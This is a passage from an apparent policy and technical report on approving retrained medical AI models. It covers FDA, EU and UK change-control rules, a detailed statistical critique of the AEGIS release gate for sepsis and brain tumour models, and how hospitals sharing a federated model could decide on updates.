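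Public summaries of the device should also outline the planned changes, the tests and the results a new version must achieve, though manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Most of this is advice, but the FDA can require labelling and notification as part of a plan.

Even if the manufacturer supplies a version history, it may never reach the night-shift doctor who needs it. The hospital has to get it to her, preferably before the new version issues its first alert.

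### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself without human review, including through continuous learning. It regards these plans as more complex, encourages manufacturers to discuss them early, and suggests limiting what an automatic update may change.

A boundary can let a worse version through if it uses the wrong measure. Suppose the software may install a new version if the number of alerts on the same stored patients stays within 10% of the current 240. A version that raised 240 alerts would pass even if only 40 were true, compared with 60 for the current version. A limit on how far true alerts could fall would stop it, but the software could apply that limit only if it had confirmed diagnoses for those patients.

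A plan can also let versions differ between hospitals if it states which local conditions justify the difference. Sepsis models are a good candidate for this because the second Epic model needed very different thresholds at different health systems. But local versions add work, since three annual updates at three hospitals would produce nine versions to test and describe, compared with three if the hospitals shared each version.

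Small hospitals also have too few cases for a convincing test. If C has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and a local version detects 30 of those 50, the measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. The test could hardly distinguish a version that meets the 60% minimum from one that falls well short.

### How common plans and retraining are

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, according to MedTech Dive, but manufacturers report retraining few of them. Manufacturers may still have a use for plans for changing their models. Some may keep their models locked because they lack new data with reliable diagnoses, or because testing costs too much.

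Researchers also need different sources to count plans and to count retrained devices. The FDA names an authorised plan in the device's authorisation letter, so researchers can look for plans in public documents. A manufacturer that retrains a model under a plan records the change in its own files and updates the labelling, but doesn't make a new submission. A count based on submissions would miss that retraining, and miss more of it as plans became common.

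The FDA may not learn the details of updates made under the plan until the manufacturer makes a submission for some other change. That submission should summarise the updates. The FDA uses the summary to understand the current device and does not intend to review again whether the updates were adequate, so the quality of the original plan matters a great deal.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

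Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act contains a similar but much less detailed rule. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

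This wording clearly fits a model that learns continuously, but it is less clear whether a model that stays fixed for a year between retrainings "continues to learn". The Act counts a change as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it at the first assessment, so a yearly retraining with tests and limits set beforehand probably has a good chance of avoiding a new review.

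Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that manufacturers must still comply with both the AI Act and EU medical device law. A planned update could therefore avoid a new assessment under the Act but still need the notified body's approval as a change to a medical device. The firm expects the EU to move AI requirements into device law or its guidance, which might eventually bring the two sets of rules together.

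The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to two dates. The later one, 2 August 2028, is meant for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, so it should apply to medical devices that need a notified body. Until then, a manufacturer that retrains such a device in Europe mainly has to satisfy device law.

### The British route is still a draft

The UK framework does not yet formally include change control plans. Under the existing rules, the manufacturer has to decide whether a change is significant enough to need another assessment. The MHRA found in its AI Airlock programme that manufacturers and approved bodies, the UK counterparts of notified bodies, struggle to apply this test consistently to AI.

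The maker of PANProfiler Colorectal, software that analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer, improved the training data and the model between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Performance rose, while the intended purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. The existing rules could in principle treat this as a non-significant change, but they don't say so clearly. Without clearer guidance, some manufacturers may ask for a full reassessment of every small improvement, while others may release a clinically important change without enough scrutiny.

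Whether a change needs a new review also depends on the device and how clinicians use it. Retraining may be minor for one device and significant for another, and a workflow change that removes a clinician's confirmation can matter even if the model stays the same. The MHRA recommends guidance on what a plan should contain, which changes it may cover, and when a change to an AI device is significant.

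The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 that would create a formal route for planned changes. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that once an approved body had approved the plan, the manufacturer could make the changes without full recertification. The route would exclude the lowest-risk devices (Class I) and general laboratory diagnostics, since approved bodies don't oversee them. PANProfiler is a general diagnostic, so the draft would not solve the problem in its case.

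The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government on future rules, published its recommendations on 10 September. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports its central conclusion that regulation should follow a product through its whole life, because current approaches largely suit products that change little. The commission also calls for continuous monitoring in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The recommendations are not rules, and the government plans to respond separately.

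### When another company changes the model

Change control plans are designed for manufacturers that decide when their models change. A manufacturer may not have that control if its device is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model often supplied by another company. If the supplier changes the model behind a tool like Penda's AI Consult, the tool's warnings may change even though its maker has changed nothing.

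Suppose a prescription checker flags 90 of the 100 dangerous doses that doctors enter each month, and an unannounced update by the supplier lowers this to 80. If the manufacturer tests the checker only every three months, the checker could miss up to 30 more dangerous doses before the manufacturer discovers the change.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices whose AI produces text, images or other content. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA paper, on topics including risk, testing and monitoring after release.

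The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to suppliers' models that may affect safety or effectiveness, and how much control these changes need. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one possible way to handle changes that the manufacturer can anticipate.

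A plan should describe specific changes, but the manufacturer may not know what its supplier will change. It could still plan for replacing one model with another and specify the tests. The draft plan for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool for discharge summaries that was part of the AI Airlock, included changes of foundation model, with defined triggers, evidence and human sign-off. The MHRA reports that the project found such a change could be major or minor, depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and had a similar reasoning architecture.

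This approach works only if the manufacturer can keep the old model running until the new one passes. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, patients receive the new version before the manufacturer can test it. A National Law Review article on the discussion paper therefore advises manufacturers to negotiate contracts that give them timely notice of changes and access to safety information.

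The FDA also raises the possibility of a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing the supplier's trade secrets. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A file could help the FDA understand a model, but it would protect patients from later changes only if the supplier kept it up to date and promptly told manufacturers about the changes.

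Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. Patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and the FDA plans to develop a policy. For now, a manufacturer whose supplier changes a model has to judge under the existing rules whether the change affects its device significantly enough to need a new submission.

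## How an approval gate decides whether a retrained version may be released

A change control plan lists the tests that a retrained model must pass. An approval gate is the point where somebody uses the results to decide whether to release the model. A new version can't proceed until it meets stated conditions or a named person agrees.

AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, is the fullest published example of such a gate. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested it on a sepsis model and a brain tumour model. Both tests were simulations on stored data, so no patient's care depended on them. No clinician reviewed any of the versions, and the team does not intend either model for clinical use. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, describes AEGIS as supporting decisions that remain with manufacturers and the usual regulatory procedures.

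The formulas below come from the March 2026 preprint by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues. The October journal version reports the same sepsis results and adds a test on patients from a second hospital.

### Fixed test patients and incoming patients

AEGIS keeps three sets of records. The training set grows with every retraining. The fixed test set, called the golden dataset, holds records from patients whom the developers set aside at the start and never use for training or tuning. The developers test every version on this set, so a version can't score better just because its test patients were easier.

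The third set, the incoming batch, holds data from the newest patients. It shows whether the patient population has changed and how well the version already in use performs on these patients. The batch then joins the training set, whether or not the new version passes the gate.

Keeping the training records after the gate rejects a version is risky, because any corrupted records will also affect the next version. The safety of this rule therefore depends on the quality control and expert labelling that the preprint calls for before any record enters a dataset.

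### Four decisions in order of priority

A candidate is a retrained version that has not yet been approved or rejected. For the sepsis model, the gate's decision depends mainly on the candidate's sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flags) and specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag), both measured on the fixed test set.

The gate also uses a drift score, calculated from the incoming batch:

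D = number of inputs whose values have shifted / number of inputs monitored

The sepsis demonstration monitors 34 inputs, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each input's distribution in the new batch with its distribution in earlier data. Some of the 34 tests would give a positive result by chance, so the demonstration uses a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test.

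With s for the candidate's sensitivity, the rules are:

1. Reject if s < 0.65.
2. Otherwise, send the candidate to clinical review if s < 0.66, if specificity < 0.60, or if 0.723 − s > 0.015.
3. Otherwise, give conditional approval if 0.30 ≤ D < 0.70, or if a combined score for matters such as fairness and explainability is below its limit.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Conditional approval means release with closer monitoring, and clinical review means people must validate the candidate before release. The order of the conditions matters when a candidate meets more than one. A candidate with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a drift score of 0.50 is rejected, although the drift score alone would have led to conditional approval.

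The first approved version had a sensitivity of 0.723, which stays fixed as the reference value. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.015 gives 0.708, so under the written rule, every candidate with a sensitivity between 0.65 and 0.708 goes to review. Afdideh and colleagues stress that all these limits are illustrative. A manufacturer would have to derive its own from a formal analysis of the potential harm from missed cases and false alerts.

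### A separate alarm for the version in use

Rejecting a candidate protects patients only if the version already in use still works. AEGIS therefore checks that version separately, and an alarm goes off if any of these conditions holds:

- r < 0.65
- r ≤ g − m
- D > 0.90

Here r is the released version's sensitivity on the incoming batch, g is its sensitivity on the fixed test set, and m is a margin of 0.02 to 0.03.

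The alarm can accompany any of the four decisions. Approval with an alarm means a new version is ready while the old one may be failing. Rejection with an alarm is the worst combination, because the hospital has no acceptable replacement for a version that may be unsafe. The escalation path determines who must respond and how quickly.

Ordinary incident reporting would probably miss such a decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues' review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in an FDA database. Drift does not count as an adverse event, so nobody can report it there, even when accuracy falls sharply.

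As the preprint defines it, the alarm tests the last version that received full approval, even if the hospital has since installed a version with conditional approval. The alarm's first two conditions still apply to the older version, so it doesn't test the newer one, which is supposed to get closer monitoring.

The margin m is also small compared with chance variation. An early batch in the sepsis demonstration had about 1,626 patients, of whom perhaps 143 had sepsis. The standard error of a sensitivity near 0.74 would be almost 4 percentage points, so a version that hadn't changed at all would fall 2 to 3 points short in about one batch in four. (No alarm went off in the first five batches, but five quiet batches in a row would also happen about a quarter of the time.)

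### Eleven versions of a sepsis model

The sepsis data came from a public competition in 2019. Hospital A supplied data on 20,336 patients, and the team held out 4,067 of them as the fixed test set. The team trained the first version on 8,134 others. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The team retrained it ten times, giving 11 iterations including the first.

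| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Hospital A | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | 0.000 | Approve, six times | No |
| 6 | Half hospital A, half hospital B | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 from hospital A | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 with extreme artificial values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
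| 9 | 3,000 from hospital A | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 with corrupted values and outcomes | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

AEGIS gave eight approvals and one each of the other decisions. Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five batches to produce particular decisions, so the results mainly confirm that the software follows its rules, as they acknowledge. They also report that a gate with only the 0.65 floor would have rejected iteration 10 and approved everything else. Each further check changed at least one decision, which is to be expected because the team built a batch for each check.

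Rejecting iteration 10 was an easy test, because any sensible gate would stop a model trained on such corrupted data. The team had reversed the recorded outcome for 80% of septic patients and 30% of the others, and added heavy noise to every input. The 25,000 corrupted records made up 51% of the training set and would remain there for iteration 11. The demonstration ended at iteration 10, so it did not test this harder case.

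The model also had an advantage that a real warning system would not have, because it used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care. Its most important inputs included the length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. A real system would have much less information, so its scores would probably be lower and less stable.

#### A lower score that needed no review

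The iteration 7 candidate went to clinical review with a sensitivity of 0.702, but the iteration 8 candidate was approved with a lower sensitivity of 0.697. Under the written rule, both would go to review because their sensitivities are below 0.708.

The preprint reports only that the second candidate passed all the checks. The journal version states that the floor and the comparison with the first version would have sent the candidate to review, and attributes the approval to the alarm channel "with gold-standard deferral". Apparently, an alarm overrides the comparison.

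Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the old version strengthens the case for installing the new one. This would be persuasive if the new version had done better on the patients who set off the alarm, but it qualified on the fixed test set, where its sensitivity was more than five points lower than that of iteration 5, the last version with full approval. The batch that set off the alarm was also artificial, made by multiplying every monitored input by five and then shifting it further. In a real hospital, such values would more likely come from a broken data feed than from new kinds of patients, and the remedy would be to repair the feed.

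#### Twice as many false alerts, approved

The gate compares each candidate's sensitivity with the first version's, but specificity only has to stay above 0.60.

The published papers do not give the number of septic patients in the test set. In the first training set, 714 of 8,134 patients (8.8%) had sepsis. If the test set has the same share, it contains about 357 septic patients and 3,710 others. The first version would then find 258 septic patients and raise 249 false alerts. The version approved at iteration 9 would find 294 but raise 534 false alerts. The share of alerts that are true would fall from 51% to 36%.

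Some hospitals would accept that exchange, but it changes the workload of everyone who answers alerts, and AEGIS approved it without human review. Specificity could have fallen to 0.60, with 1,484 false alerts, before the rule required a review.

Conversely, the candidate that did go to review may not have been a worse model. At iteration 7, the chance that the model ranked a random septic patient above a random non-septic one was 0.922, the same as for the first version. The candidate found about seven fewer septic patients and raised about 63 fewer false alerts. This looks like the effect of a higher alert threshold, which the developers reset at each retraining. A reviewer who saw both figures might just lower the threshold.

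### How much of the decision is chance

Afdideh and colleagues compare raw scores with fixed limits and justify this by the size of the test set. But sensitivity depends only on the septic patients in it. With 357 of them and a sensitivity of 0.65, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 357) ≈ 0.025

and the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

Taken by itself, the review zone between 0.65 and 0.66 covers only candidates that detect 233, 234 or 235 of the 357 septic patients. The gate rejects a candidate that detects 232, and one that detects 236 is above the zone. A candidate whose true sensitivity was 0.655 would land in the zone in only about one test in eight, so whether a person reviewed it would depend almost entirely on chance.

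Comparing the candidate with the first version, where that comparison applies, fixes much of this problem. A candidate then goes to review if it detects 233 to 252 patients. If its true sensitivity is exactly at the floor, it would be rejected about half the time and reviewed almost all the rest of the time, with about a 1% chance of passing both checks. If its true sensitivity is 0.68, it would be rejected in about one test in eight and pass without review in about another one in eight.

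How well the repair works depends on the first version's sensitivity. If that had been 0.67, the tolerance would extend down only to 0.655, and the review zone would shrink back to 0.65–0.66.

The preprint also proposes a useful measure of how firm each decision is. The manufacturer draws many random samples from the test patients, repeats the decision for each sample, and reports how often the decision is the same. For a candidate that detected 234 of 357 septic patients, about 55% of the samples would lead to review and most of the rest to rejection. A hospital could ask for human review whenever fewer than, say, 90% of the samples give the same decision. The review zone would then widen when the test set is small.

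#### A floor that no model is likely to fail

Another limit is a negative predictive value of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of unflagged patients don't have sepsis. Afdideh and colleagues present this limit as an assurance that staff can safely treat unflagged patients as lower risk.

A model that never flagged anyone would pass this limit. All 4,067 patients would be unflagged, and 3,710 of them don't have sepsis, so the negative predictive value would be 0.91. The candidate rejected at iteration 10, which missed more than half of the septic patients, would score about 0.95. When a disease is uncommon, a limit on negative predictive value has to be much closer to 1 to provide any protection.

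The fairness check also seems lenient. Sensitivity differed by up to 12 percentage points between age groups or between the sexes without changing any decision. The team calls such differences small, yet a loss of just over 1.5 points across all patients is enough for clinical review. Part of the 12 points may be chance, since each third of the patients by age would include only about 119 with sepsis. That is a reason to use a larger test set, because the present one could hardly detect moderate harm to one group.

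### Drift scores that trigger nothing

With 34 inputs, the ranges for the drift score translate into counts:

| Inputs that have shifted | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | None |
| 11 to 23 | Conditional approval |
| 24 to 30 | None |
| 31 to 34 | Alarm for the version in use |

A batch with 14 shifted inputs leads to closer monitoring, as happened at iteration 6. If 28 had shifted, the gate could approve the candidate outright and no drift alarm would go off. Such a candidate should fail the preprint's general formula for approval, which requires a drift score no higher than the moderate range. But the software's priority list has no decision for this case and ends in approval. The simplest correction would be to give conditional approval at any drift score of 0.30 or above.

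The team also changed the lower limit during the work, from 0.35 to 0.30, after a calibration on iterations 0 to 5. In practice, this lowered the trigger from 12 shifted inputs to 11. The change affected none of the 11 decisions, since only iteration 6 had a score in the range. The calibration does not seem to support the change, because every drift score in those iterations was 0.000, which fits either limit equally well.

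#### The size of the batch changes the score

For the journal version, Afdideh and colleagues tested the drift score on a real difference between hospitals. They drew 100 random batches from hospital A and 100 from hospital B and compared each batch with earlier data from A. They didn't adjust the limits for hospital B.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, hospital B | Batches from B that reached 0.30 |
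|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from hospital A reached 0.30, so the score produced no false alarms. This is much better evidence than the artificial batches provide, because nobody had designed the difference.

The score rose from 0.04 to 0.54 even though the difference between the hospitals was the same in every row. Larger samples make smaller differences statistically significant, so the score reflects the number of patients as well as the amount of drift. With several thousand patients per batch, the same difference might push the score above 0.70, where it triggers no action.

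Small hospitals have the opposite problem, since the gate can miss a real change. Hospital C in the running example has about 1,000 patients a year, or 83 a month. If its patients changed as much as A's and B's differ here, monthly batches would never reach the limit, and C would need about six months of patients to detect the change reliably. But in batches of 100, every score from hospital B was higher than every score from hospital A, so a lower limit for small batches would have separated them perfectly.

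The score can't detect every kind of drift, whatever the batch size, because it measures each input separately and leaves out the outcome. If the hospitals adopt a new definition of sepsis, all 34 inputs may look the same as before. The alarm could still detect that the released version had become less accurate, but only after somebody had confirmed which patients had sepsis under the new definition.

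### When the fixed test set resists change

The brain tumour demonstration used a different rule for its model, which outlined tumours on MRI scans. The team scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The gate rejected a candidate if its average score on a fixed test set of 200 previously treated patients was below 0.676 or below that of the last released version. The team left out conditional approval and clinical review, arguing that a model for planning treatment is either good enough or not.

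Training began with 200 treated patients and added more at each iteration. After 1,150 patients, the team switched to scans from before surgery. The gate rejected the first two candidate versions, approved the next five and rejected the last five.

The last five rejections show a weakness of a fixed test set. As the training set came to include more scans from before surgery, the candidates got worse at the old kind of scan, and their score on the fixed test set fell from 0.742 at iteration 7 to 0.707 at iteration 11. Over the same period, they improved on incoming scans, which were now from before surgery, and their score on those rose from 0.892 to 0.931.

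Afdideh and colleagues treat the rejections as successful enforcement. That is probably right if the hospital still scans treated patients. But if it now scans most patients before surgery, the gate would block the better model, because the test set comes from last year's patients. A fixed test set alone can't show which situation applies. The manufacturer could add a second test set for the new group and require a minimum score on each, or keep separate models for the two groups.

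The alarm in this demonstration was weaker than the one for sepsis. It went off whenever a candidate scored lower on its incoming batch than the previous candidate had on the previous batch, which would happen about half the time even if nothing changed between batches. At iteration 3 the score fell from 0.748 to 0.745, and the paper says the alarm correctly flagged a divergence. Given about 200 scans per batch and the spread of the scores, the standard error of the difference was about 0.03, ten times the drop. All three alarms followed drops smaller than one standard error.

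The alarm also didn't test the version in use. At iteration 9, the version from iteration 7 was still in use, but the alarm compared two later candidates, both of which the gate had rejected.

### Small losses that add up

When a gate compares each candidate only with the version before it, small permitted losses can add up, which Feng and colleagues call bio-creep. If the gate allows each release to lose up to δ in sensitivity, sensitivity could fall by up to k × δ over k releases.

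Random measurement error can also let a declining model through the gate. Suppose each retraining lowers true sensitivity by one percentage point, the tolerance is 1.5 points, and the standard error of the measured difference is 1.3 points. If the gate compares each candidate with the previous version, every candidate has about a 65% chance of passing, however many came before it. If the gate compares each candidate with the first version, the chance is about 65% for the first candidate, 35% for the second and 12% for the third.

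A fixed reference can allow later improvements to be lost. The version at iteration 5 had a sensitivity of 0.753. A candidate with a sensitivity of 0.709 would still be within the tolerance of the original 0.723, although it would find about 16 fewer of the 357 septic patients than the version it replaced. The preprint's general formula also forbids any loss from one iteration to the next, but the sepsis rules omit this requirement. The gate approved iteration 3 at 0.742 after iteration 2 had reached 0.745.

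The brain tumour rule, by contrast, requires each candidate to score at least as well as the last released version. This prevents bio-creep, but if one version scores well by chance, every later version has to match that score. The change control plan compares each candidate with both the original and the previous version, which would limit both bio-creep and the effect of a lucky score if each comparison allowed a small margin.

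#### How large the margin should be

The preprint recommends a stricter test, called a non-inferiority test, for real products with fewer than about 500 patients to test on. The manufacturer calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the candidate and the reference:

Δ = candidate's sensitivity − reference sensitivity

The candidate passes if the lower end of the interval is at least −δ, where δ is the largest loss that clinicians would accept. The manufacturer therefore has to provide good evidence that the candidate isn't too much worse, whereas a comparison of raw scores would pass any candidate that didn't look too much worse.

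Suppose the candidate and the first version each find 258 of the 357 septic patients. Each finds 11 whom the other misses. The measured difference is zero, and the 95% interval is

0 ± 1.96 × √22 / 357, or about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points.

The candidate passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 1.5 points, even though it did exactly as well as the first version. The manufacturer would need about 2,100 septic patients to give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing at 1.5 points. Since 8.8% of patients have sepsis, the test set would need nearly 24,000 patients in total, about six times as many as it has now.

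The preprint advises that the simple comparison is enough above a threshold of 500 patients. The total of 4,067 is far above that, but sensitivity is calculated only from the septic patients, and there are just 357 of them. A manufacturer that can't find more septic patients has to choose between a wide margin, which allows real losses in sensitivity, and a narrow one, which blocks many good versions. Clinicians should take part in that choice because it depends on how harmful a missed case is.

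Any margin gives less protection when the manufacturer can try repeatedly. If a candidate that is truly three points worse has a 12% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tries five such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is nearly half, assuming the attempts are independent. AEGIS retrains at every iteration, so a rejection is always followed by another attempt. Reusing the same test patients also gradually favours versions that happen to suit them. The manufacturer could limit the number of attempts per year, or keep a second test set for the final decision.

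### When alerts change the outcomes

Applying the gate also requires knowing which patients truly had sepsis. Early treatment after an alert can hide this, the feedback problem Vaid and colleagues simulated in 2023.

This can make the worse of two versions score higher on a test. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The released version flags 75 of them, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 25 of those. The records then contain 75 septic patients, 50 of whom the released version flagged. A candidate would have flagged 55 of those 75, but only 5 of the 25 patients whose sepsis was prevented. It scores higher on the recorded cases, although it would have flagged only 60 of the original 100 patients, compared with the released version's 75.

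| | Recorded cases flagged | Prevented cases flagged | Measured sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 50 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 67% | 75% |
| Candidate | 55 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 73% | 60% |

The candidate looks six points better but is 15 points worse. If the hospital installed it, doctors would get no warning for 20 of the 25 patients whom early treatment had saved. The alarm could also go off falsely. If the released version had scored 75% on the fixed test set, its 67% on the new records would trigger the alarm, even though the apparent decline was due to the alerts working.

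The bias can also favour the released version, which looks better than it is if its alerts prompt the orders that count towards the definition of sepsis. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the scores by how much.

AEGIS relies on expert review of the labels and excludes uncertain cases until the experts resolve them. This helps with careless or inconsistent labels. But if a patient got antibiotics early and stayed well, an expert reading the chart can't know what would have happened without the drugs. Excluding all such patients would remove many of the cases in which the model was most useful.

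A fixed test set of patients treated before the model entered use avoids the problem, because no alert had influenced their treatment. This is a good reason to keep the set even as it ages. For newer patients, the hospital could record which ones had an alert before treatment and report results for them separately. It could also switch off the alerts for a small random group, which would give outcomes unaffected by alerts, but some of those patients might then receive antibiotics later than they should. An ethics committee would have to approve this first and might reasonably refuse.

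## Who approves an update when many hospitals share the model

A gate such as AEGIS turns one set of test results into one decision. When several hospitals share a model, the same version can help patients at one hospital and harm patients at another, so the hospitals also have to agree on whose results count.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C together treat 1,000 patients with sepsis over two years. The coordinator retrains the shared model, and each hospital runs the old and new versions on its own septic patients.

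| Hospital | Septic patients | Detected by version 1 | Detected by version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 (80%) | 504 (84%) | +24 |
| B | 300 | 234 (78%) | 240 (80%) | +6 |
| C | 100 | 75 (75%) | 65 (65%) | −10 |
| All | 1,000 | 789 (78.9%) | 809 (80.9%) | +20 |

Overall sensitivity rises by two percentage points, although C's falls by ten. C has so little weight in the overall figure that its sensitivity could drop to 45% before overall sensitivity fell below its old level.

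Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that, under federated averaging, a hospital whose updates differ a lot from the others' has little effect on the shared model. The model can then end up biased against that hospital, even if the hospital contributed as much to the training as the others did.

### Four approval rules

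If each hospital votes for whichever version detects more of its own patients, four possible rules give these results:

| Who decides | Result | Septic patients detected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator, from the overall figure | Version 2 everywhere | 809 |
| A majority of hospitals | Version 2 everywhere | 809 |
| All hospitals, each with a veto | Version 1 everywhere | 789 |
| Each hospital for itself | Version 2 at A and B, version 1 at C | 819 |

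Letting the coordinator decide is quick and keeps everyone on one version. But C's doctors get a worse model without having agreed to it, and a coordinator run by hospital A may not be neutral. The coordinator could protect C by refusing any version that performs more than five points worse at any hospital. That rule would block version 2, so A and B would lose their 30 extra detections, just as they would under a veto.

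A majority vote doesn't account for how many patients each hospital has or how much each hospital gains or loses. Suppose another version raised A's sensitivity by four points and lowered B's and C's by one point each. It would detect 24 more patients at A and four fewer elsewhere, but would lose the vote two to one. Weighting the votes by patient numbers would let A decide every vote alone, because it has 60% of the patients.

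A veto protects C completely, but it blocks more harmless updates as the federation grows. Suppose a harmless update has a 5% chance of looking harmful in any one hospital's test. The chance that at least one hospital blocks it is 14% with three hospitals and 72% with 25. A hospital could also threaten a veto to win an unrelated argument about money.

*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a real network in which the institutions must agree on an algorithm before it runs at any site, which gives each of them something close to a veto. The rule protects each hospital's computers and records from code it hasn't accepted. The power to block a release for other hospitals' patients is much stronger.

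Letting each hospital choose detects the most patients here, because every hospital uses the version that works best for it. This assumes the hospitals' tests are right and false alerts don't affect which version is better. If version 2 halved the false alerts at C, doctors there might reasonably accept some loss of sensitivity.

### Running two versions at once

If hospital C declines version 2, it also misses that version's other fixes, such as one for false alarms in dialysis patients. A doctor who works at both A and C has to remember which errors to expect at each hospital. The manufacturer must support both versions, and any US change control plan must allow for them.

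Retraining also gets more complicated. All hospitals have to start a training round from the same parameters, so C would help train version 2 further while its doctors still used version 1. When version 3 arrived, A and B would compare it with version 2, while C would compare it with version 1. After a few releases, each hospital could be using a different version.

The version C keeps will also become outdated as C's patients and equipment change. A right to decline should therefore have a time limit, perhaps a year, after which C either installs a newer version or switches the alerts off. Otherwise C might still be using version 1 five years later, with nobody at the manufacturer who remembers how it works.

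The coordinator could instead try to build a version that works well at every hospital. Hatherley and colleagues describe a method that gives more influence to the hospitals where the model does worst, and warn that it can worsen results at the others. Suppose this method produced a version with a sensitivity of 82% at A, 79% at B and 74% at C. That version would detect 803 patients, six fewer than version 2, but sensitivity at C would fall by only one percentage point instead of ten.

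Another option is to let each hospital adapt the shared model to its own patients. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation that used 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. At 24 centres, the adapted model did better than the one the centre had trained alone. It did slightly worse at the remaining centre, whose own model was the best of the 25.

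Centres whose own models were weak gained the most. Part of this may be an artefact, because a centre that scored low by chance would tend to show a larger gain. This approach would also require testing and approving 25 versions at every update.

For three hospitals, combining two of the rules seems best. The coordinator would reject any version that fell below an agreed minimum at any hospital, and each hospital could decline a version that passed for a limited time. With a minimum sensitivity of 60%, version 2 would pass, hospitals A and B would install it, and C would probably wait for version 3.

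### Small hospitals may not have enough cases to choose

C can use its right to decline only if it can tell that version 2 is worse. Suppose that, of C's 100 septic patients, version 1 finds 15 that version 2 misses, and version 2 finds 5 that version 1 misses. The measured loss is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 18.5. With only one year of patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 2, and C could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

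C's default rule then matters more than the test. If C installs every version it can't prove is worse, it would install version 2 on the basis of a year of data. If it installs only versions it can show are no more than five points worse, it will reject most versions that are just as good as the old one.

The hospitals that benefit most from sharing a model may often be in C's position. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated models with models that each hospital trained alone, using records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals, the smallest of which had 86 patients. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, which are also least able to test the models they receive.

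The size of the gain depended heavily on the type of model. The chance that the model ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor rose by an average of five to six percentage points for a neural network and a random forest, but only 0.2 points for logistic regression. A small hospital can therefore gain very little from a simple shared model and still risk an update making the model worse.

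C has enough patients to measure false alerts, because about 950 of its 1,000 patients a year don't have sepsis. To measure sensitivity, it could wait for more sepsis cases or test jointly with other small hospitals that treat similar patients. Joint testing works only if the patients really are similar, which the hospitals would have to check.

### How secure aggregation hides a faulty contribution

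Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the hospitals' contributions, so a reviewer who sees version 2 fail at hospital C can't inspect them individually.

In the earlier lactate example, hospital C's coefficient was 0.10 and the shared coefficient was 0.43. Suppose a fault in C's data feed changes its coefficient to −0.50. Without secure aggregation, the coordinator would see the three hospitals' coefficients, 0.50, 0.40 and −0.50, and phone hospital C. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the patient-weighted total of 3,700 (3,000 + 1,200 − 500), so the shared coefficient becomes 0.37 and doesn't look wrong.

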